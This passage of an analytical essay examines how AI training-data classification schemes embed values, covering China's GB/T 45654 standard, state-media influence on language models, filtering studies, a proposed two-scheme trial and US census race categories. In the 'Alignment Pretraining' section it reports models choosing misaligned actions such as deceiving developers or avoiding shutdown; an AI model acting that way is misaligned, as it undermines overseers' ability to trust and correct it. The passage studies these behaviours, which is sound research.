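| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Other legitimate rights | No minimum | 20 |
| Unreliable content | 2 | None | No minimum | 20 |

The scheme divides discrimination most finely. Region of origin, occupation, age and health each have a class, so a provider can count insults against people from one province separately from insults against delivery drivers. Discrimination based on sexual orientation has no class and would have to go under "other".

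By contrast, violence and pornography share one class, and another covers endangering national security, endangering the national interest and harming the national image. A leaked military plan and an embarrassing photograph of a polluted river could get the same label, and a log of removals by class would not show how many of each were removed.

The quotas also rank the risks. A provider needs at least 50 test questions on age discrimination but only 20 on endangering someone's physical or mental health, which presumably includes suicide. Together, the minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions and 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords a provider needs, and the provider decides what the rest will cover.

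The two reliability risks apply only to certain services, such as medical information, and do not count as "illegal and unhealthy". A website full of false physics could therefore stay well under the 5% limit. One of the two risks covers content "grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception". Including "mainstream perception" is a value judgment, because a true but unpopular claim could fail that test.

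### Two classes that leave the decision to the reader

Most of the classes under socialist core values describe an act, such as inciting separatism or promoting terrorism. An annotator can ask whether an article promotes terrorism or only reports on it. "Harming the national image" describes an effect, and an accurate article can have that effect. The scheme has a separate class for "false and harmful information", but the national-image class does not require the content to be false.

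A provider therefore has to decide alone, for example, whether a report on a corrupt county official harms the image of the nation or only of the official. It also has to decide whether the author's intent matters, and whether it matters if foreigners read the report. Two careful annotators could reach opposite answers without either breaking a rule.

Another companion standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), has safety examples about a user who wants pirated software and one who asks how to build a perpetual-motion machine. Neither falls under core values or discrimination, where annotators are most likely to disagree and worked examples might have helped.

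The contents of "Other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations" are defined outside the standard, so they change whenever a law changes, even if the standard isn't revised. A provider must still find 200 keywords and 50 test questions for this class, so it has to choose which prohibitions to cover, and covering too many is safer for the company than covering too few.

TC260's forerunner to the 2025 standard defined the overall term "illegal and unhealthy information" by reference to 11 illegal and 9 unhealthy types in an earlier internet regulation. The 2025 standard has no such definition, only a note that the term refers "mainly" to the 29 risks in the first four groups.

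All four residual classes describe content to remove, and no class protects material that quotes, reports or studies such content. If the farm workers' union published its page in Chinese, the foremen's insults could count as discrimination by nationality, and naming a foreman could count as damaging someone's reputation.

### What the percentages mean in practice

If 6% of a news site's 100,000 articles are offending, dropping the site removes 6,000 offending articles and 94,000 acceptable ones. At 5%, the provider could keep the site and filter it. The sites most likely to exceed the threshold are those that report heavily on crime, protest and discrimination, so a corpus could lose much of its text on those subjects while keeping its text on subjects such as cooking.

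The standard sets no sample size for this check. If a provider reads 200 articles, a site with a true rate of 6% has about a one-in-three chance of passing, because the sample may contain ten or fewer offending articles. A site with a true rate of 4% has an 18% chance of failing.

A threshold also implies a price. Let $t$ be the threshold and $f$ the share of offending documents that a later filter would catch. Let $H$ be the harm done by one offending document in the training data, and $B$ the benefit of one acceptable document. If a designer puts the threshold where harm and benefit balance, then

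$$t(1-f)H = (1-t)B, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{H}{B} = \frac{1-t}{t(1-f)}$$

With no later filter, a 5% threshold implies that one offending document does as much harm as 19 acceptable ones do good. But the standard also requires providers to filter all training data. If the filter catches 80% of the offending documents and spares the acceptable ones, the ratio rises to 95. The drafters may have had other reasons for the rule. For example, a source with many offending pages may be untrustworthy in other ways, and inspectors can easily check a fixed limit. Still, the calculation gives critics a specific claim to dispute, that one offending document does as much harm as 95 acceptable ones do good.

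After filtering, inspectors check the data by hand. They draw at least 4,000 items for each mode (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96% must pass, so up to 160 items in a sample of 4,000 can fail. At a 4% failure rate, a corpus of 100 million documents would contain about 4 million failing documents. A sample of 4,000 would estimate the true rate to within about 0.6 percentage points.

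Every failure counts equally toward the pass mark. The result would be the same whether the 160 items were pornographic advertisements or insults aimed at people from one province. A designer who cares about the difference would need a limit for each class as well as an overall one.

A second check uses keywords and classifiers on at least 10% of the data and has a stricter pass mark of 98%. An inspector may learn less from it, because the standard allows the provider to use the same tools for filtering and checking, and a keyword search finds very little in data already filtered with the same keywords.

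The rules are much stricter about personal information. As written, a corpus could pass with 160 items inciting subversion but fail because of one phone number included without the person's consent or another legal basis. Inspectors draw another 4,000 items, and every item containing personal information must have such a basis. If one document in a thousand lacked one, the corpus would have less than a 2% chance of passing.

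Other Chinese laws prohibit incitement regardless of what a sampling test permits, and the keyword quotas are highest for the political classes, so the comparison doesn't show that regulators care more about phone numbers than about incitement. This is why a reader should collect all of a scheme's numbers before drawing conclusions from any one of them.

### Questions that a model must not refuse

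Both content checks on training data cover only the text the provider kept. Nobody has to sample what was discarded, so a provider that throws away half of its acceptable text passes as easily as a careful one. For training data, the standard therefore penalizes wrongly including text but not wrongly removing it.

The drafters handled a model's answers better, by requiring each provider to build two banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model must refuse and one that it must not. The second bank covers China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health, with at least 20 questions on each. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first bank and may refuse at most 5% of those from the second.

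This stops a company from making its model safe by having it refuse all political questions. But the refusal test does not measure whether an answer is true or complete. A model trained on little critical reporting could answer every history question fluently and still leave out most of what went wrong.

The company also writes both banks. It could put "How many people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961?" in the first bank as harmful to the national image, or in the second as a question about history. Publishing the banks would show how each company had classified such questions.

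The same idea would work for filters. A public body could collect a few hundred documents that a filter must keep, such as court reports that quote slurs, medical pages about sex, and histories of terrorism. It could then reject any filter that removes more than a small share of them.

### A scheme of values to promote

The training-data companion also requires developers to use alignment data (fine-tuning data that shapes a model's values) that fits "human values or ethics", but it does not say what those are. *CVC* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), from a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gives one possible answer. It presents a corpus of 257,609 short rules about right and wrong behaviour, sorted under 12 core values and 50 more specific values derived from them.

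The core values are the official "core socialist values", which the Chinese state promotes through schools and the media. They include prosperity, democracy, freedom, equality, patriotism and dedication. The team derived the other 50 from published literature and a structured consultation of experts. GB/T 45654 uses the same phrase as a heading, but lists eight prohibitions under it, none of which mentions freedom, equality or dedication.

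Under a list of prohibitions, a document stays in the training data unless it matches a prohibited class, but under a list of values, a rule enters the corpus only if it matches a listed value. Curators using a list of values can therefore exclude something by leaving a value off the list, without needing a vague class, and the omission is hard to notice.

The team started with two American collections of moral rules, Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus. It removed near-duplicates and then had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B discard rules that were incomplete, had nothing to do with the core values or did not fit the Chinese framework. Only 11% of the first collection and 34% of the second survived. These figures do not measure how far American and Chinese values differ, because they combine all the reasons for removal. A designer should record each reason separately.

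The remaining rules came from Chinese material, including Zhihu, *People's Daily* (the party newspaper) and Xuexi Qiangguo (a state study app). Rules about personal conduct still outnumber those about society and the nation. Wu and colleagues mainly attribute this to the American collections, but those supplied only 27% of the initial rules, so other causes probably contributed.

People checked a sample of 36,000 rules, about one in seven, and language models handled the rest, although the paper's conclusion describes the whole corpus as human-annotated. Two annotators read each sampled rule, and a third settled disagreements. They found only 204 rules that conflicted with Chinese values, so the earlier filtering had already removed nearly everything they would have objected to.

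To test the corpus, the team wrote situations on six sensitive themes, including suicide, firearms and politics. Each situation came with an answer based on the new corpus, one based on an American rule and a distractor. Five Chinese evaluators chose the corpus's answer between 87.5% and 98% of the time on average, and between 68% and 96% of the time on politics. Qwen2.5-72B chose the corpus's answer on politics only 39% of the time, less often than GPT-4o or Llama 3, even though it had done much of the filtering.

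The team picked the themes from areas where it had already found American rules that clashed with Chinese values, so the test shows that five people preferred the Chinese rule in known conflicts. It can't show that the 50 derived values are the right ones, or that people in China would rank them alike.

### A hazard list from outside government

MLCommons, an industry consortium based in the United States, released version 1.0 of its AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024. The benchmark tests chat models' answers against 12 classes of hazard: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content and specialised advice.

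Both lists cover defamation, privacy, intellectual property and hostility towards groups, but they classify harms differently. AILuminate has one class for hate, while GB/T 45654 has nine for discrimination. AILuminate also has separate classes for suicide, child sexual exploitation and weapons of mass destruction, none of which has its own class in the Chinese list. TC260 told providers in the standard's 2024 forerunner to watch for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that deceives people or copies itself, but the 2025 standard omits that passage.

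AILuminate's categories also reflect value judgments, though none covers subverting a state or harming its image. What counts as a "non-violent crime" depends on whose criminal law applies. Defamation and intellectual property, which have their own classes, are serious matters that AI companies also get sued for. Political propaganda has no class. MLCommons grades most systems against a set of reference models, so what counts as good depends partly on what the industry already achieves.

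### Would any safety list look partisan?

If the six questions reveal value judgments in both a Chinese state standard and an American industry benchmark, they might make any list look partisan. A hostile reader can always find a missing class, call a boundary arbitrary and suggest a motive.

CSET's descriptions of the standard show how much framing matters. In its introduction to a 2024 draft, CSET wrote that the draft focused mainly on content "the Communist Party finds objectionable", and gave pornography, hate speech and defamation as examples alongside criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Most governments object to defamation, but in that sentence it looks like a party preference. CSET's introduction to the final version describes the standard as designed to improve safety and security and does not mention the Party. In an earlier note on the 2024 forerunner, CSET more usefully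 distinguished some of the risks that are widely recognised internationally, such as algorithmic bias and copyright infringement, from others that are specific to China's censored internet.

The objection is right that a value judgment alone is no evidence of partisanship. Every safety list requires value judgments, since someone has to decide that content such as suicide instructions is harmful enough to include. A missing class is also weak evidence, because every list leaves out countless things. An omission matters when it conflicts with the scheme's stated purpose, as when a list of the main safety risks has no class for weapons of mass destruction.

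A fairer test is whether each class still applies when the protected group or institution is replaced with a rival. Gender discrimination passes because it covers insults to both men and women, and defamation passes because it covers lies about an official as well as lies about the official's critics. In GB/T 45654, three of the 31 classes fail as worded: subverting state power and the socialist system; endangering the country's security, interests or image; and undermining national unity and social stability. The second, for example, doesn't cover an article that damages Japan's image. "Other content prohibited by law" can't be tested without reading the laws. The remaining 27 pass, although a company could still apply them one-sidedly.

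A class can fail the test and still be legitimate, since most states have laws that protect the state itself. Germany's criminal code, for example, punishes people who insult the federal republic or maliciously bring it into contempt, but a court has to find that they did so in a particular case. "Harming the national image" requires neither insult nor malice, and a company decides what counts, not a court. The company may lose its filing if it keeps too much, but it loses nothing if it removes too much.

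The objection defeats a reader who stops after finding value judgments, but one who applies the same test to every class and compares several schemes can still tell the schemes apart. None of the 12 AILuminate classes names a government to protect, and only a few of the Chinese ones do. The drafters could keep those few and make them easier to judge by separating national image from national security, defining both, and having providers report how many items they removed under each.

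## Measuring what a scheme does to a model's values

Reading a scheme can reveal its value judgments, but not whether they reach the model. A quota that looks dull may change a model's answers more than a clause that looks alarming. The best evidence so far that politically controlled text changes a model's answers comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), which reports six studies of whether governments that control the press also influence AI models they don't own or regulate. They could do so because developers train those models on web text, some of which comes from the press.

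### Six studies of state media

In the first study, researchers searched CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models, for Chinese state-coordinated text, meaning text that the state scripts or selects. They broke each of the collection's 189.5 million Chinese documents into runs of five words and compared these with two known sets: news articles that the authorities had scripted, and articles from the study app Xuexi Qiangguo. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, were similar enough to count as matches. That is about 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the study's companion website. A curator who checked only the overall rate would miss that it was far higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, with a peak of 24% for keywords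 about Communist Party plenums.

Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so in the second study the team tested whether models had memorised state text. Given the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed 3% to 10% of them, at least as high a share as for phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the models were trained on such text, but it doesn't show that the text changed their answers.

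The third study was an experiment in which the team continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, on Chinese documents. The model was suitable because its original data contained little or no Chinese state media, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). After training on only 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer in almost 80% of comparisons with the original. After 64,000, it called China a democracy, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

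Some of that 80% has nothing to do with scripting. The team also trained copies of the model on unscripted articles from state-controlled media and on general Chinese web text, and *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable. Scripted news had the largest effect and general web text the smallest. The effect of scripting is therefore the difference between those two, which is smaller than the 80% figure suggests. The comparison is also imperfect because the general text came from CulturaX, which contains state-coordinated documents. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team also cautions that recently added documents influence models more easily, and these articles were added last.

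In the fourth study, the team asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and had a language model judge which answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. It chose the Chinese-language answer 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Nine people also rated GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each had come from. They found the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons about China, and in about half of those on other subjects. The roughly even split on other subjects makes it unlikely that the model is simply more polite in Chinese. A fifth study found the same pattern using questions from real users.

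The sixth study used 6,051 prompts and covered 37 countries. Each country is home to most speakers of its official language, so one media system probably produces much of the text in that language. The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government when answering in the local language rather than in English. In countries with a free press, the language made little difference.

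Waight and colleagues describe the result across countries as correlational, and the comparisons between Chinese and English are also correlational. Countries with unfree media differ from others in many ways, including how much their citizens write online and what they write about. A developer may also have fine-tuned a model differently in each language. Only the Llama experiment gave different text to copies of the same model, so it is the main evidence for the causal claim. The other studies make it plausible that something similar happened in commercial systems.

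### What happened with newer models

Peer review took almost a year and a half, and by the end the companies had retired most of the models in the paper. The team therefore repeated the memory test on ten newer models and the audits by language and by country on nine, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main results held. On the 828 questions in *Model Audit*, every model still gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. The site's pretraining results, which come from the only experiment on a model's training, are still from Llama 2, the oldest model used.

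Newer models completed more of the state-media phrases from memory than older models did, but the test conditions favoured them. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the newer models could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones, and the scoring now accepts the best match anywhere in the reply. The newer models were also told to continue the text without comment.

The team also changed how it handled refusals. In the original paper, a refusal went to the judge like any other reply and usually lost. In the new audits, the team dropped every question that a model refused in either language. *Cross-National Audit* reports that this removed 2.5% of GPT-5.5's questions and 33.6% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's from the comparison across countries.

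Dropping refusals gives a fairer comparison of the answers that remain, but what a model refuses is part of its values. Meta's Oversight Board, which independently reviews the company's content decisions, tested ten commercial models with identical requests for political criticism. Osmonbekov gives the average refusal rate as 34% for countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% for freer ones, although Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests. An audit that leaves out refusals would miss that difference, so it is sensible to report the result both with and without them.

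### Political leanings across whole corpora

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compares three open models (Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia) with their training data. The researchers sampled documents from each corpus, used language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and then recorded each political document's stance on eight issues, such as migration and welfare.

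Their test of the models is worth copying. It uses 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. Each statement has six versions, including a negation and a reversal, and each version goes into 12 prompts. The model answers each prompt 30 times, which gives 2,160 answers per statement. A model that agrees with everything will agree with both a statement and its negation, so its score will end up near zero.

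Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.66 and 6.29 to one. The stances in the data closely matched those of the models, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each correlation rests on only eight issues and the pretraining corpora resemble one another even more closely, with an average correlation of 0.96. Falcon's answers would therefore probably match Olmo's corpus about as well as Falcon's own. The paper calls the link associative and doesn't claim that changing the data would change the model in proportion.

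Different teams used different filters, yet every corpus leaned the same way on all eight issues. This is evidence against the view that the details of curation matter a great deal. Curation mainly affected how strongly a corpus leaned, most clearly on foreign policy and free-market economics. But these teams were trying to remove junk, not sort text by political content. A scheme with a class such as "harming the national image", from the Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025, could have a much larger effect.

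### Filters, topics and text about AI

Researchers studying quality filters first looked at whose writing the filters remove. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 paper by Gururangan and colleagues, who found that filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages linked from Reddit favoured text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Developers have since changed their filters, and newer research looks more at how filtering affects the model.

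Some research suggests that developers filter too much. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad text in bulk, and that a small set of excellent pages lacks the variety pretraining needs. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that large models, if trained for long enough, tolerate text classed as low-quality and even benefit from it. A public body that worries about whom its quality filter excludes therefore has a technical argument for loosening it, at least for a large model.

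A filter can also do harm while raising scores on the usual tests. *FineVision* (2025), a paper on data for models that handle images and text, cites an experiment in which Pouget and colleagues kept only the images with English captions. The resulting model scored higher on tests centred on the West, but it understood other cultures less well and did worse for poorer groups. Whether a caption is in English is about as objective as a label can be, but using that label to decide what to keep still did harm.

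Filtering schemes with the same purpose can remove very different text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on the same samples of English web pages. One list of banned words mostly caught terms for sex, while another caught terms connected with racism and misogyny. Of two classifiers for offensive language, one flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the other flagged. The sexual word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men, but a quality filter removed a larger share of the mentions of men. A developer who calls a corpus "filtered for harm" has therefore said very little about its contents. Stranisci and Hardmeier did not train a model on the filtered text.

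Wettig and colleagues did train models, and their experiment comes closest to testing a scheme by itself. They sorted one pool of web pages in three ways: by their 24 topics, by their 24 formats, and into 24 clusters that an algorithm found. For each scheme they used the same method to choose the share of every class, aiming at the same two tests, and then trained a model with one billion parameters on 29 billion tokens. These are some of the scores, in percent:

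| How the team sorted the pool | Average of nine tests | HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | ARC-Easy (school science) | Social IQa (social situations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsorted | 51.6 | 57.5 | 62.2 | 49.9 |
| Clusters | 53.2 | 59.4 | 66.1 | 50.7 |
| Topics | 53.7 | 56.2 | 70.3 | 47.8 |
| Formats | 53.4 | 60.9 | 65.8 | 47.4 |

The average scores for the three schemes differ by only half a point, but the models have different strengths. Sorting by topic produced the best score in school science but a slightly lower score in everyday common sense than no sorting. Both hand-made schemes lowered the score on social situations. With only one model per scheme, small gaps could be chance. Still, sorting the same documents under a different scheme seems to produce a noticeably different model, even when the average scores are close.

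The clearest experiment on conduct concerns text about AI itself. For *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, changing only what the models read about AI systems. They then gave each model situations with two possible actions, one of them "misaligned", such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. In two of the models, specially written documents about AI made up about 1% of the training text. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

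| Training text | Questions that the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers replaced the filtered documents with others from the same corpus to keep the amount of training text about the same. Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more, and the effect carried over to questions the examples did not cover. If this holds for other values, what a scheme promotes may matter more than what it prohibits. The comparison favors adding examples, though, because language models wrote almost 15 million documents for the experiment, whereas the curators of an ordinary corpus can only sort what people have already written.

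Filtering for safety can also backfire. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a finding by Longpre and colleagues that removing toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity. *Alignment Pretraining* points to later studies in which including some toxic text in pretraining led to safer models in the end, because the models learned what a bad answer looks like. A designer who has defined "toxic" should therefore consider keeping the label and some of the toxic documents, at least until a test shows that deleting them all is better.

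### Whether fine-tuning removes the effect

Developers fine-tune nearly every model before the public uses it, which might remove a value picked up in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* gave its four models the same fine-tuning, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. It then tested them with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The fine-tuning had narrowed the gap between the models, but the one pretrained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one pretrained with good examples.

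After fine-tuning, the model trained on extra documents about bad AI unexpectedly behaved better than the ordinary model, perhaps because it had learned more clearly what to avoid. So a scheme's effect before fine-tuning doesn't reliably predict even the direction of its effect afterwards. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining left a misalignment rate of 15.2% after fine-tuning, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. A public body could therefore correct an existing model without paying to train it again.

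These results come from fairly small models, with one training run for each kind of text. Only about 150,000 of the example conversations dealt with safety. Those were mainly about toxic or dangerous requests, whereas the test was about deception and seeking power. Fine-tuning aimed at the tested behaviour might have removed more of the difference.

Fine-tuning can also push a model in the same direction as pretraining. Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3 already had its political leaning before fine-tuning. Its first fine-tuning dataset contained less political text than the pretraining corpus but leaned the same way, and more strongly on five of the eight issues.

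Fine-tuning data may contain few examples of other values. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) drew up a list of human values and used it to classify 6,501 items from a widely used preference dataset published by Anthropic. It put 37% of the items under information seeking and 31% under wisdom and knowledge, but only 3% under justice and human or animal rights. The last figure may be too low, because each item could have only one value, so a factual answer about prisoners' rights might count as information seeking. Even so, the dataset has few examples that could correct something objectionable a model learned about rights in pretraining.

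### What the experiments leave out

Most of this evidence shows the effect of including or excluding particular content in a model's training data. Waight and colleagues chose text by its origin. *Alignment Pretraining* chose it with keywords or had it written. Neither experiment shows how models would differ if two committees drew different boundaries through the same documents, which is the question a designer faces. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared schemes but trained no models, and Wettig and colleagues trained models under several schemes but tested their skills. None of these studies measures how the scheme alone affects a model's values.

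A public body can argue about which documents to include and leave the classes to engineers if content alone shapes the model's values. If the boundaries between classes also shape them, the people who define the classes are making political decisions, even if they don't realize it.

### A trial with two schemes

A scheme affects pretraining only through a rule that turns its labels into shares of the training text, such as "drop this class" or "give every class the same amount". To isolate the scheme's effect, a trial has to keep that rule fixed and change only the classes.

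Suppose two committees disagree about labour disputes. Scheme A gives them a class of their own, while scheme B puts them in "Business". Each scheme has 24 classes, and the rule gives every class an equal share of the training text. If class $k$ gets the share $w_k$ and makes up a fraction $n_k$ of the pool, then a subject that makes up a fraction $n_s$ of the pool, and lies wholly inside that class, gets

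$$\text{share of the subject} = w_k\,\frac{n_s}{n_k}$$

Suppose labour disputes make up 0.5% of the pool, and scheme B puts them in "Business", which makes up 10%. Under scheme A, labour disputes are their own class and get 1/24 of the training text, or about 4.2%. Under scheme B, "Business" gets that same share, and labour disputes are a twentieth of it, or about 0.2% of the training text. The second model is trained on a twentieth as much text about labour disputes, although nobody on either committee proposed to include or exclude anything.

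A public body could run the trial like this:

1. Fix the pool. Finish removing spam and duplicates before applying either scheme, and save the list of documents.
2. Label the whole pool twice, once under each scheme, with the same labelling program. Have people check a sample from every class.
3. Apply the same rule to both sets of labels and draw two training sets with the same number of tokens. Shuffle each one, because documents near the end count for more.
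4. Train two small models with the same design, starting parameters and settings.
5. Give both models the same fine-tuning, and keep copies from before it.
6. Ask both models the same 400 questions about the disputed subject, written before training starts. Include questions about strikes that do not mention any real company or country.
7. Show judges the two answers to each question in random order, without saying which model wrote which. Ask which answer is more favourable to the strikers.

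Measuring a scheme's effect on a model's values takes a modest amount of computing. A training run with one billion parameters and 29 billion tokens, as in Wettig and colleagues' experiment, needs about 120 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. This assumes the usual six calculations per parameter per token and a chip running at 40% of its top speed. Each run for *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours.

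The measure is the share of questions on which model A gives the more favourable answer, with ties counted as half. If the scheme makes no difference, this share should be close to 50%. For $n$ questions and a measured share $\hat p$, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With 400 questions and a share near one half, the margin of error is 4.9 percentage points either way. If model A wins 232 of the 400, its share is 58% and the interval runs from about 53% to 63%, so the two models differ. A share of 52% would not be enough to show a difference. The trial has about a four-in-five chance of detecting a true share of 57%, and it would probably miss anything much smaller. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

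The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Forty questions in ten wordings each provide less evidence than 400 different questions, so it's better to write 400 questions, ask each in several wordings and average the results. In *Model Audit*, accounting for answers that came from the same prompt made the standard errors about 30% larger. A similar increase here would raise a margin of 4.9 points to 6.4.

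Testing a category takes even less compute if the category is used only in fine-tuning. The Apertus team's label "controversial", for example, determines which standard a model's reply has to meet. To test another definition of the label, the team could re-sort the same prompts and fine-tune a second copy of the same base model, without repeating any pretraining.

### How such a trial can mislead

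The margin of error covers the choice of questions but does not cover chance in the training itself. Two models trained under the same scheme will also differ a little if their documents arrive in a different order, and with 400 questions that difference could look significant. The remedy is to train at least two models under each scheme and first compare the models that share a scheme. If they differ as much as models from different schemes do, the trial has not found an effect of the scheme. Each run takes only 120 hours, so there is little reason to skip this step.

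A paired comparison can also hide a leaning that both models share. In *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers about China were more favourable in Chinese only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. This made it look fairly even-handed. *Cross-Model Audit* compared models with one another and found DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China in both languages. In the trial, a third model trained on an unsorted sample of the pool would show which scheme had moved the answers, and how far. The unsorted sample isn't neutral, because it has the pool's leanings, but it gives both schemes the same point of comparison.

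Labelling errors can be mistaken for effects of the scheme. If the program recognises labour disputes well but often mislabels pages about business, the two models will differ partly because of those errors. Checking samples by hand shows how common the errors are. If one scheme is much harder to apply, that is also a useful finding, because its errors would occur in real use too.

Models used as judges have their own leanings. Waight and colleagues first had GPT-4o judge the GPT models and Claude Opus judge the Claude models, then later used a panel of six models from different companies for most of the comparisons. A panel is better, but models trained on similar web text may make the same mistakes. People from more than one side of the dispute should judge at least a hundred of the pairs.

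It is easy to choose questions that guarantee a result. If every question concerns the subject where the schemes differ most, the trial will find the largest effect available and show nothing about the rest of the model. Another hundred questions on subjects that both schemes treat alike would serve as a control. The models should score about the same on these, as GPT-3.5 did in both languages on questions unrelated to China. If they don't, something other than the boundary has changed.

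Small models also answer badly. Ceron and colleagues found that models without fine-tuning gave inconsistent answers and weak political signals, so a trial that tests only such models may miss a real effect. Testing after light fine-tuning is more informative, although the fine-tuning may itself add or hide values.

The hardest problem is that a model with one billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and a larger one could react more strongly or less. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* finds that large models can train well on text that filters would reject, so they may also be less sensitive to where a boundary lies. But in Waight and colleagues' audits, the gap between Chinese and English answers grew with model size, which suggests that larger models may be more sensitive. Repeating the trial at two or three sizes would show whether the effect grows or shrinks with size. If it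 shrinks quickly, the committees probably don't need to keep debating that boundary.

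## Deciding who drafts and who approves, with US census race categories as the test case

A trial can show two committees how much a category boundary changes a model's answers, but someone still has to choose the committees and settle any disagreement that remains. A public body can assign five powers to different people: proposing a category, testing it, commenting on it, approving it, and deciding to have no category at all. Dataset projects seldom record who holds each power. The US government has kept a fairly full public record for its racial categories since the 1990s. In September 2026 it proposed dropping race from the 2030 census, which would be a use of the fifth power.

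### Labels chosen on the doorstep

In 1790 Congress wrote the categories into the census law: free white people, other free persons, and slaves. For the 1890 census it wanted more detail and listed white, black, mulatto, quadroon, octoroon, Chinese, Japanese and Indian. Census takers were supposed to identify octoroons, people with one black great-grandparent, at the door. The Census Office thought the resulting figures were misleading, and it dropped the quadroon and octoroon categories for 1900.

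The Census Bureau itself created the "Mexican" race category used in 1930. Census takers had to record people as Mexican if they or their parents were born in Mexico and they were not "definitely white" or definitely of another listed race. They counted about 1.4 million people this way, who could give their views only afterwards. The Mexican government and Mexican American groups protested. The label mattered because US law then allowed only white people and people of African descent to become naturalised citizens. For 1940 the Bureau went back to counting most Mexican Americans as white.

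In 1960 the Bureau began mailing out forms, and by 1970 most households filled in their own. People now chose their own label from a list that officials still wrote. This greatly changed the count of some groups. The number of American Indians, for example, rose by more than 70% between 1970 and 1980, far more than births could explain, because many people identified as Indian for the first time.

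### Directive 15 and the yellow postcards

Under the civil rights laws of the 1960s, an agency trying to show that an employer was shutting people out had to compare the staff with the local population, which works only if both counts use the same categories. In 1977 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Statistical Policy Directive No. 15 to standardize the categories. The directive set four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White) and a separate ethnicity, Hispanic, whose members could be of any race. An early draft counted immigrants from India as white, but the final version counted them as Asian after an Indian American association objected.

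The first revision took four years. According to the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997), a committee from more than 30 agencies drafted it under 13 principles, including one that any change should rest on sound research. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics ran three national tests, and OMB made the decision.

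Many campaigners had wanted a "multiracial" box. The committee proposed letting people mark several races instead, and many of the same campaigners supported that. This is the better design because a single box would have put someone with Black and white parents in the same category as someone with Chinese and Samoan parents, and nobody could have separated them afterwards. When people mark several races, anyone can still get a multiracial total by counting those who marked more than one.

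The classification of Native Hawaiians was more contentious. The committee wanted to leave them under "Asian or Pacific Islander". About 7,000 people sent printed postcards asking the budget office to class Native Hawaiians with American Indians instead, as indigenous people. Tribal governments opposed this because they considered the figures for that category essential to running federal programmes for American Indians. The commenters did not ask for a separate category because they thought the committee's recommendation against new categories had ruled it out, but the budget office then created one for Native Hawaiians.

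The office therefore chose an answer that the consultation had discouraged people from suggesting, which it could do only because it was free to depart from the draft. A custodian who publishes a draft scheme for comment should also ask what is missing and say plainly that new categories are possible.

### A residual category with 23 million people in it

The 1997 rules kept "other" off most federal forms. Congress made an exception in a 2005 spending law, which requires a "Some other race" box on the census and on the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly survey. The box was meant for the few people who didn't fit the other categories. Bentley and Jones (2017), who led the Bureau's research on the question, reported that it was the third-largest race category in both 2000 and 2010, and warned that it might be second in 2020. It was, if people who also marked another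 race are included.

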